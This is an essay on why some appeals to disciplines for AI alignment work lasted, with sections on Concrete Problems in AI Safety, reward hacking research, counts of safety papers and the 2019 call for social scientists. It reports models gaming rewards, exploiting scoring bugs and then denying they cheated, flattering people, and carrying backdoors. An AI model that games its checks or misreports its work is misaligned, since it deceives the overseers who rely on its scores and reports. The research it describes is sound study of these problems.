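# Why some appeals to academic disciplines produced lasting AI alignment work and others faded

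## What is an appeal to a discipline, and how can we tell whether it lasted?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, which also covers robustness, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), evaluation and protection against misuse. Nobody can write down everything people want as a list of rules, so one common approach is to train systems on human judgements about which answers or actions are better. The people judging have limited knowledge and many biases, and a capable system can produce answers that sound right but are wrong in ways they will miss. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, divided the work into three parts: defining human values, gathering data about them, and finding learning algorithms that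 generalise from the data. Only the third part is clearly a job for machine learning researchers.

A discipline-targeted appeal is a published argument that alignment needs the members of a named discipline, with some account of what they would do. The second requirement excludes many texts, such as open letters urging scientists in general to worry about AI. Irving and Askell described their paper as a call for social scientists, and Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI safety* that the survey exists to recruit mathematicians. Sometimes a list of problems serves as the appeal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), for example, sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems.

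The earliest of these appeals was to mathematicians. A commenter in the 2026 forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, presented alignment as more a mathematical problem than a programming one. Appeals to lawyers and economists came much later, in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) and the essay *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, appeals to many disciplines at once and sorts its research questions by field.

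| Date | Audience | Appeal | What the authors asked for | What they offered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2012–2014 | Mathematicians | MIRI, as recalled in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* | Work on alignment as mathematics | Small problems cut to mathematicians' taste |
| June 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Amodei and colleagues | Work on five accident problems | A review of earlier work and suggested directions |
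| February 2019 | Social scientists | Irving and Askell | Experiments on how well people judge arguments | Conversation and collaboration, no grants |
| 2025 | Many disciplines | The Alignment Project | Answers to questions sorted by discipline | Grants from a fund of over £15 million |
| January 2026 | Legal scholars | *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* | Use of legal rules, reasoning and concepts in AI design | A research agenda and an offer to collaborate |
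| 2026 | Economists | *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* | Research chosen by the risk it addresses | Open questions |
| September 2026 | Mathematicians | Levine | Solutions to open problems, arranged by mathematical field | A public problem repository, lists of institutes and funders |

### Measuring whether work lasts

Uptake is easy to see because it only requires that people from the discipline start alignment work after an appeal, whether or not the appeal caused it. Sustained work is a harder standard because the work must also continue for several years, draw in new people, and carry on after the first grant ends and without the people who made the appeal. The three appeals from 2026 are too recent to judge by this second standard.

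One way to tell whether an appeal lasted is to count how many people from the discipline who published their first alignment paper in a given year published again at least three years later. The count needs a baseline, because many computer science authors also stop publishing. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked people who posted computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. Of the roughly 155,600 people who posted one in 2021, 87,539 (56 percent) posted none in 2025. Some of them will return. Another 36,574 people had started before 2021, posted nothing that year, and posted again in 2025, so a single blank year exaggerates how many people have left.

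Their figures for newcomers are a better benchmark. Among people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022, those with an experienced co-author were 19.2 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those on all-newcomer teams, or 1.37 times as likely. These figures imply return rates of about 71 and 52 percent. An appeal has done respectably if its recruits return at close to those rates, particularly because the study counted any computer science paper as a return, not just a paper on alignment.

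One figure for safety itself is much lower. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 20,690 people published AI safety or AI ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and that only 4,564 of them, or 22 percent, had more than one. This isn't a retention rate, because someone whose first paper came out in 2025 had no time to write a second, and the dataset omits preprints and two of the largest conferences of 2025.

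Doctoral students are evidence that a field has attracted support beyond its founders. Returning authors are not enough to show this, because a dozen loyal founders can keep a field publishing for a decade. A student gives several years to a topic, and a supervisor who agrees to it is betting that the discipline will hire the graduate. The students to count are those in the discipline's own departments, under supervisors who had no part in the appeal. This evidence arrives late, since a thesis appears years after the student decides to write it.

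Research posts also count as lasting once someone has funded them a second time. The Fields Institute in Toronto invites applications for two-year fellowships in mathematics for AI safety on its page *Centre for Mathematical AI*. These fellowships show uptake, but the test of whether it lasts is whether they are funded again after the two years. The same goes for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman co-founded in September 2026. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that MAISI started with US$10 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (Jackson) reported that it was still looking for other donors in November.

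The last measure is how much work remains after excluding the appeal's authors and their regular collaborators. Roytburg and Miller did a similar test on the links between safety and ethics research. In their network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp, and this rose to 90.5 percent after they removed the 300 best-connected authors. Just 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two camps. Work between fields can therefore seem well established overall while depending on a few people who might change jobs.

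Citations are a poor measure of whether an appeal lasted, because researchers can cite a paper in an introduction without changing their own work. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy signal of how a community has received an idea. Machine learning researchers can also cite a call for social scientists hundreds of times without a single social scientist having answered it.

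Application counts have a different fault. They measure interest at the moment when someone offers money or a job, so they vary with the size of the offer and the state of the applicant's profession. The mathematician who opened the 2026 forum thread describes colleagues who fear AI will take their work and are asking what to do instead. An institute advertising to mathematicians that year would have received many applications almost regardless of what it proposed.

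### Four outcomes

An appeal has led to sustained work when recruits come back to do more, students join, posts are created, and the work continues without its founders. It has faded when no more papers followed the first wave, or when hardly any appeared at all.

A third possibility is that the work is absorbed, which means it continues under another name, often by different people. This can easily be mistaken for fading. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers write about "transparency" where safety researchers write about "interpretability", though both are concerned with opaque models. Anyone searching for one community's keywords would miss the other's papers, so it is better to search for work on the same task. It also matters who does the work. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and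 a person judges between them. If machine learning researchers ended up running those experiments, the research would have survived, but the appeal to social scientists would have failed.

Finally, some appeals revive after years of quiet. The commenter who recalled MIRI's early pitch adds that MIRI later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time. Mathematicians began to gather again when the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran its six-week *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* in late 2025, and Levine's survey and MAISI both followed in September 2026. It is unclear whether the earlier appeal contributed to this revival. A participant in the commenter's thread asked whether the strategy of tempting people with neat little problems had ever brought anyone in.

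### Five explanations and a rival

Sociologists had a theory of such outcomes before any of these appeals existed. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) asked what social conditions allow a new movement to emerge, gain prestige and settle into stable institutions. They defined a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They proposed that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field are unhappy with its direction. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, and places (laboratories, conferences, departments) where members can regularly meet potential recruits. Its members must also frame their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

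MIRI knew of this work, having published an interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), in July 2014, about when it was trying to attract mathematicians. Frickel thought it largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He thought the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them. He also acknowledged that single case studies don't generalise, and wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (Understanding Society, 2014) criticises the theory as mostly a list of favourable conditions, with little about how they operate in particular cases. Unlike Frickel and Gross's movements, many alignment appeals come from outside the discipline. This difference may matter because the discipline's members can simply ignore them.

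Five explanations for why some appeals lasted overlap substantially, and each relies on a mechanism that could turn out to be wrong.

Attached funding is the simplest candidate explanation. A grant pays for students and time away from teaching, so a curious academic can change subject. If funding explains which appeals lasted, funded appeals should outlast unfunded ones, and work should decline when the grants end. An unfunded appeal followed by years of research would be evidence against this, as would a generously funded one whose grantees returned to their old topics. The comparison is imperfect because funders like to back fields that are already active.

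Benchmarks have no obvious counterpart in Frickel and Gross. A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a score, on which different groups can compare their methods. Newcomers can use it to find out quickly whether an idea works, without knowing people in the field or sharing their concerns. The effect is best tested within a single appeal. If benchmarks attract newcomers, then among the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed, those that acquired benchmarks should have drawn more outsiders than those that didn't. If all five grew at similar rates, benchmarks had little effect. If researchers came to improve the scores and left once the scores neared their maximum, benchmarks produced uptake without sustained work.

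An institutional home is an organisation that employs people to do the work and can train their successors. If having such a home is what makes research last, research that has one should survive its founder's departure. Without one, there should only be scattered single papers by people who then returned to the work their departments had hired them for. A long-lived body of work with no institutional home would refute this idea, and an institute that never produced a second generation of researchers would weaken it.

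Publication venues matter because hiring committees tend to trust the journals and conferences they know. On this view, junior researchers stay only if their own discipline's outlets accept alignment papers, while tenured researchers can stay regardless. Irving and Askell's call appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal and an unlikely place to reach psychologists. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI will bypass peer review when necessary and release results as lecture notes or blog posts, which will provide a test of this view. If young mathematicians build careers on such releases, venues matter less than this view implies.

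Methodological fit is the degree to which researchers can contribute with the methods and standards of evidence they already use. Appeals that ask a discipline for its ordinary work should do best. This is the hardest of the five to test fairly, because anyone can find a misfit once an appeal has failed, so fit has to be judged from the original text. The 2019 appeal fits well. Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters and a human judge that needed no machine learning, though they conceded that most social science studies people as they are, while alignment researchers need the best judgement people can give. If little work followed, fit alone was not enough. Levine promises mathematical problems that a working mathematician can approach with no background in AI safety, but a commenter in the forum thread suspects that many are ill-defined or intractable.

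These causes tend to occur together. MAISI combines money, posts and the seminars of a mathematics department, so if it succeeded, it would be hard to tell which of them was responsible. Cases with only some of the causes are more useful, such as good fit without money or grants without lasting posts.

The work might have happened without the appeal, because AI became more capable and more commercially important, which attracted researchers. If so, the amount of work should have been growing before the appeal and continued on the same trend after it, disciplines that received no appeal should have grown about as fast as those that did, and surges should coincide with events in AI. Growth alone can't show that an appeal worked, because computer science as a whole was also growing. Li and colleagues counted about 155,600 people posting computer science papers to arXiv in 2021 and about 308,600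 in 2025, so a safety topic that doubled its number of authors in those years only grew as fast as computer science overall.

The mathematicians' revival seems to give the rival explanation only partial support. The thread's opening post attributes colleagues' new interest to AI systems that prove career-defining theorems, not to an invitation. But it also warns that senior mathematicians are leaving for AI companies without having thought about the risks at all. Events may have prompted them to move without determining where they would go, so an appeal could still influence their choice. That effect would be smaller than recruiting people who had no prior interest, and a count of new arrivals could easily miss it.

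## Why did machine learning researchers take up safety problems in such numbers?

Machine learning has responded far more than any other discipline that alignment researchers have appealed to. Accounts of that response often begin with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and five colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. They thought safety research could be justified without scenarios about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which public discussion of AI accidents focused on at the time. They also thought that relying on such scenarios made the discussion speculative and imprecise.

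"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but take too many resources to check often, which creates a need for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks people cannot easily judge themselves. Or the objective may be right and the system may still do harm because of how it learns, either while trying things out (safe exploration) or when it meets conditions unlike its training data (distributional shift).

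Two OpenAI researchers wrote in the company's statement *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that many people in machine learning had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published the same day, gave machine learning researchers a place to start. It illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposed a first experiment.

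| Problem | What the robot might do | Proposed first experiment | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it takes longer | Move a block past randomly placed vases, with no instruction to avoid them | Shrank, then reappeared in work on agents that use software tools |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Environments where an agent can distort its own view | Grew enormously |
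| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because nobody has time to check each item | Learn a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown in only a tenth of episodes | Grew, largely as training on human feedback |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | A suite of toy worlds with avoidable catastrophes | Continued under its own name |
| Distributional shift | Use factory-floor chemicals in an office | A speech recogniser that knows when an accent or noise has defeated it | Continued, mostly as robustness research |

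### Reward hacking, from worry to research problem

The worry behind reward hacking is that a powerful machine might follow its instructions to the letter and produce something nobody wanted. In that form, the worry gives a machine learning researcher nothing to work on. Amodei and colleagues restated it in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect more of it. The designer writes the reward to represent some goal, and a hack is a way of scoring highly that defeats that goal.

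Small systems already exploited flaws in their objectives. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing agents had found glitches that let them win. Readers could still have blamed careless designers, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traced the failures to six general causes. One is that an agent usually sees only part of the world, and its reward depends on what it sees. Another is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can earn that reward by pouring it down the drain.

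"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then listed ten possible remedies, which it called preliminary. Several came from techniques its readers knew: capping the reward, combining several rewards, or training a second system to look for cases where the first scores well but a person would disapprove. The paper also suggested trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would not exploit. Most earlier work on the subject had been theoretical, so the paper called for experiments that would make the problem happen.

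In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues introduced a set of tiny games on a grid. The games that test for a badly specified objective have a reward the agent can see and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit. The designer wants it to complete laps, but it can keep earning reward by stepping on and off the same tile. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms, and both became good at collecting the visible reward but failed on the hidden score. A student could now study the worry about badly specified objectives by measuring the gap between the two scores and trying to close it.

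Researchers still define reward hacking by the same gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as Δ(x, y) = r⋆(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r⋆(x, y) is the real value of answer y to prompt x and r̃(x, y) is the score used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers with a high r̃ while r⋆ falls.

This way of stating the problem leaves out some harms. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five definitions to real systems and looked for aspects of the harm that the framework did not address. One limit is that the definition of an accident starts from what the designer had in mind, so a system that harms people while doing exactly what its designer wanted doesn't count.

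### What became of the five

Reward hacking grew because companies began to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Amodei and colleagues had warned that a learned reward might be absurdly high in some cases and that an agent could exploit this. According to Wang and colleagues, language models have done so through padding, flattery and invented reasoning. They say reward hacking has gone from a "theoretical curiosity" to a systemic risk. Newer training methods replace the reward model with automatic checks, such as tests on computer code, and models have learned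 to game those too.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported models exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The same models disavowed cheating when asked about it, so they had not just misunderstood the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. Models trained on it learned to mention them, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several ended up fixated on mischievous creatures. Such feedback loops were another of the six causes on the 2016 list. The report is also notable for coming from MIRI, because Amodei and colleagues had contrasted their own approach with MIRI's, which they described as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning.

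The meaning of "scalable oversight" changed as research on it grew. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), the difficulty was mostly that checking an agent's work was too slow or expensive to do often, so the agent would see its true reward only occasionally and have to infer the rest. One suggestion was to train a model to predict the reward, and the paper cited earlier work that had done so with direct human feedback. RLHF uses the same idea, and Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, co-authored early work on it. Once RLHF became routine, researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight" for the harder problem that debate is meant to address, in which people can't judge an answer even with plenty of time.

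Research on side effects had the opposite history. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the obvious remedy, penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, would also lead it to try to stop everyone else from changing them. Later researchers found better penalties. Relative reachability penalises an agent for putting states of the world out of reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for greatly altering its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Both worked in small grid environments. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), they are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require the state of the environment to be observable, and no agent on the open internet can observe all of it.

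Research on side effects shows signs of a revival. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to accept any scoring function and adjusts the penalty's size as the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. As the title shows, this is now work on scalable oversight. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) studies side effects in language models that operate software. Most earlier work of that kind tested finished models, but this study trains models on examples of what to avoid. None of the trained models learned to ask which contact was intended when a request left it unclear.

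Safe exploration barely needed the appeal, since Amodei and colleagues already called it arguably the most studied of their five problems. Research has continued in reinforcement learning and control engineering. A common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as damage, below a fixed limit. New papers appeared throughout 2026, including *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) in January and *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) in September. Both cite a 2015 conference paper on safe exploration with Gaussian processes, a statistical tool for estimating unknown functions, so they build on work that predates the appeal. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends this line of research to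 RLHF.

Distributional shift also had a long history in statistics, econometrics and machine learning. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model trained on one distribution and used on another to perform well often, and to detect when it was performing badly. Researchers now study the first goal mainly as robustness and domain adaptation, and the second as calibration and out-of-distribution detection.

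The old grid games give a rough idea of how hard these problems remain. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote them as text and gave them to four language models from 2025 without explaining the rules. All four scored close to the maximum on the safe-exploration game. On the distributional-shift game, their average scores ranged from −55 to −7, against a maximum of about 40. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, the loop that Leike and colleagues had designed nine years earlier.

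The lack of instructions about what the designer wanted may explain only part of one model's low hidden score. When the researchers told it to complete laps, the score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what another model reached without being told. Training smaller models directly on the reward widened the gap between visible and hidden scores. Good scores could also mislead. In a game about whether an agent accepts being switched off, one model did well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

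### A second list in 2021

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four others, also helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The later paper replaced the original five problems with four broader ones: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. It argued for starting safety work early, citing an estimate that engineers make about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development.

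Hendrycks and colleagues' largest addition was to include people who attack a model or put it to malicious use. The 2016 paper had left security aside as a related topic to concentrate on accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues criticised existing research for concentrating on attacks that alter an image by amounts too small to see, since real attackers have no reason to be so subtle. Under monitoring, they asked for tools to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They also wanted models that report their own uncertainty accurately and do not assert things they have reason to think false. External safety covered the use of machine learning to counter risks around a system, such as cyberattacks.

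This list was so broad that it is hard to tell who took it up. It defined machine learning safety as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. Thousands of people already working on robustness could fit that definition without changing their work. The list also influenced how others count the field. Roytburg and Miller's study of safety and ethics papers used a classification that follows the same broad agenda. The benchmarks and prizes that came afterwards are a better test of whether the list recruited anyone.

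### Counting the papers

A more recent count of safety papers uses a much narrower definition. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI generally, three cover natural language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second model from the same family reread the 8,374 papers classified as ethics or safety and discarded those in which that concern was only a side note. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

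Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classed general improvements in robustness as reliability. They chose this definition because AI companies use it in their own safety frameworks to determine which risks trigger action.

On this definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), when they overtook ethics papers. The conferences almost tripled in size over the period, so there would have been about 100 safety papers in 2025 if their share had stayed the same. Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers. There were 580 in 2024.

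Only one of the study's 19 safety topics, scalable oversight, shares a name with any of the five problems on the 2016 list, and it accounts for 113 papers. Interpretability has 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails) has 422, and adversarial robustness has 127. Together these three make up 60 percent of the total. Amodei and colleagues had listed transparency and security, but as neighbouring topics outside their five problems. The 2021 list is a closer match because it includes adversaries and the inspection of models, though that doesn't show that either paper caused the work.

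Almost 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, meaning scores that a program computes, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers study people, and even fewer study deployed systems. This helps explain why machine learning researchers could join so easily, since they already had the tools to produce the evidence the field accepts. A psychologist or a lawyer would have brought a kind of evidence that safety papers rarely use.

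Silva and Oduro draw a different conclusion from the same figures. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's claim that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They argue that the accepted definition of safety repeats this error, because under it some people's suffering counts as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. They made three predictions in advance, specified what results would contradict them, and found that all three held. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 78 percent of ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities.

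That zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sorting rules put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer measures meant to avoid it. The most convincing is the vocabulary of the abstracts, which they coded separately from the classes. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in the language of safety. Papers rarely use that language even when safety measures cause the harm, as when filters for toxic language penalise speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro also follow earlier critics in tracing the safety movement's ideas to eugenics, but a count of abstracts can't settle that historical claim. They are right on the narrower point that published safety research measures models and seldom looks at the people those models affect.

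The totals need some caution. The study covers no journals, workshops or preprints, and nothing before 2020, so it can't show what happened in the first years after *Concrete Problems*. Its least reliable step is deciding which papers to discard. A second model agreed with those decisions 85 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The totals depend even more on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, but put only 27 percent of them in their own safety class. They classed nearly a third as reliability and another third as general machine learning.

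A count of papers also doesn't show whether researchers stayed in the field. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 9,634 authors wrote only on safety, and 1,233 of them (13 percent) had more than one paper. This percentage understates commitment, because people who write several papers are more likely to touch on ethics in one of them, which removes them from the safety-only group. Still, a large part of the boom consists of people with only one paper in the data so far.

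### An audience that was already close

These numbers may be a poor guide to appeals to other disciplines. Amodei and colleagues were machine learning researchers writing for their peers about systems those peers had built. OpenAI conceded in its statement that many of the problems were not new. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023 and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a standard concern of statistics and engineering. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. The pool of possible recruits was also growing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted about 1,200 papers on reinforcement learning at five major conferences in 2025, 8.7 times as many as in 2017.

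This seems to explain the size of the response. Anyone appealing to lawyers or social scientists should not expect a thousand conference papers a year, and a smaller number would not show that the appeal had failed.

Machine learning researchers' closeness to the problem explains less about when they took up safety work. They were as close to it in 2020 as in 2025, yet in 2020, four years after the appeal, the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted only 34 papers that met their definition of safety. The number grew rapidly only after language models had become commercial products, so closeness alone had not been enough.

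It also doesn't explain why the five problems fared so differently, although the same paper presented them to the same readers. Safe exploration and distributional shift had the most earlier work behind them, and that work continued. Of the other three, which had much less, reward hacking became a major field and scalable oversight fed into a standard way of training language models. Side effects had a clear definition, proposed remedies and a set of test games, which is about as much as an appeal can provide, but research on the problem dwindled when its methods could not be extended to AI systems beyond grid-based games. Reward hacking kept appearing in the systems that researchers and companies were building, so they had to deal with it whether or not they had read the 2016 paper.

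## Why did the call for social scientists create so few posts?

Machine learning researchers encountered reward hacking in systems they were already building. Social scientists had no comparable reason to notice alignment in February 2019, when Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that if people always judged accurately, the only uncertainty in training AI systems on human judgements would be about the machine learning. But people's answers depend on how a question is phrased. For example, OpenAI noted when announcing the paper that including the word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an action to be.

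Irving and Askell wanted AI systems to learn the answers people would give if they had more knowledge, more time and a warning about their own biases. Their main example of a method that might get closer to those answers was debate, in which two AI systems are trained to persuade a human judge. The judge may be able to check an argument without being able to come up with it. Irving and Askell hypothesized that the best way to win would then be to give a true and useful answer.

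### Alaska or Bali

To illustrate debate, Irving and Askell described an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins.

The debaters could have argued about the weather instead. Bali is very hot, but this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alaska is pleasant in summer, but it is January, so the Alaska debater would lose that argument too. All the possible arguments form a tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. The judge doesn't need to see the other paths. If the Alaska debater is good at predicting which arguments will win, it will have chosen its best one, so its defeat over passports is evidence that it would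 have lost the others.

Whether debate favors the honest debater depends on the judge. A biased judge may reconsider when someone points out the bias, which helps the honest debater, or may welcome any claim that supports the bias, which rewards debaters for making such claims. Irving and Askell suspected that debate corrects the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies those of judges below it. They did not know whether most people are above or below that threshold.

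AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people take their place in debates. One idea was to add debate to a well-known study of discrimination, in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs and varied only whether the name sounded white or African American. The new version would test whether people treated the applicants more equally after reading a debate about whom to call back.

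The researchers' pilot games showed why they wanted help from social scientists. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also catch the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie fluently and quickly. An AI system might not find this hard, so the result might not carry over to machines. In another pilot, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar.

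Irving and Askell listed seven questions for social scientists:

1. How well do people judge debates without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well?
6. Would restrictions on how debaters argue make debates easier to judge?
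7. Do groups judge better than individuals?

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" took Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as its model. Tetlock found that some amateurs predicted world events much better than many professionals, and that brief training improved people's forecasts for a year or more. The hope was to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. The paper also suggested that the work might become very large, with perhaps tens of thousands of people making millions of short judgements and many social scientists organising them.

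### One employer and a narrow job

When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it said it was hiring social scientists to work on these experiments full time. Its researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and regular meetings followed. Irving and Askell also suggested that interested social scientists talk to other organisations, such as DeepMind and the research nonprofit Ought.

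The call came with no grants or university posts, so a psychologist who wanted to stay in a psychology department had to find the money elsewhere. It also didn't provide a set of questions ready for debate, although Irving and Askell knew that assembling good questions had been much of the work in Tetlock's research. They admitted that they couldn't specify all the experiments they needed because they lacked experience outside machine learning. Distill, the journal that published the call, later paused publication.

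Vael Gates was almost exactly the kind of social scientist the call was meant to recruit. Gates had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, had run an experiment with thousands of participants, and had collaborated with computer scientists at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. By 2022, after several years of asking what social scientists should do about risks from AI, Gates estimated that perhaps zero to two suitable jobs opened each year. OpenAI and Ought had advertised such roles, and DeepMind was filling one post. An applicant for that post told Gates that the early stages covered coding and neural networks, with no questions about research on people.

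Gates concluded that "social scientists" was far too broad a term. The employers wanted cognitive scientists or neuroscientists with roughly doctoral training who could program, analyse data and work with machine learning researchers, so an economist with a master's degree and no programming skills had nothing to apply for. The job didn't appeal to Gates either, because Gates had gone into psychology to understand how people work, and these experiments mainly used people to imitate an AI system as closely as possible. Irving and Askell had described their goal as engineering rather than science, and they saw this as an advantage because it left them free to train judges or exclude bad ones. Gates took it as a reason to do other work, and went on to recruit and support other people in AI safety.

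Gates was giving a well-informed impression, not a count of vacancies, and others disagreed with parts of it. Some objected that the number of jobs reflects what employers will pay for, which may be much less than the research requires. Someone who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government had found sociologists extremely useful on teams dealing with law and regulation. Neither objection is evidence that Gates overlooked many jobs running experiments.

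### OpenAI's own debates

OpenAI did start the research. In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran debates between people. Barnes had previously been a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

The team first planned a study of a kind familiar to social psychologists. Debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters, and many online workers would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who read no arguments or only one side's explanation.

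The team soon dropped this plan because they doubted that hurried online workers would produce good data, and debates still failed even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. They decided that judges should find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They could check progress towards such a high standard without careful statistics, so they mostly stopped using outside participants and worked on the rules of debate among themselves. That change removed much of the need for someone trained to run experiments on people.

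Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg that contained air, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, and a debater could switch meanings when challenged. The team responded with cross-examination, which let a debater question two opponents who could not confer, and show the judge any inconsistency.

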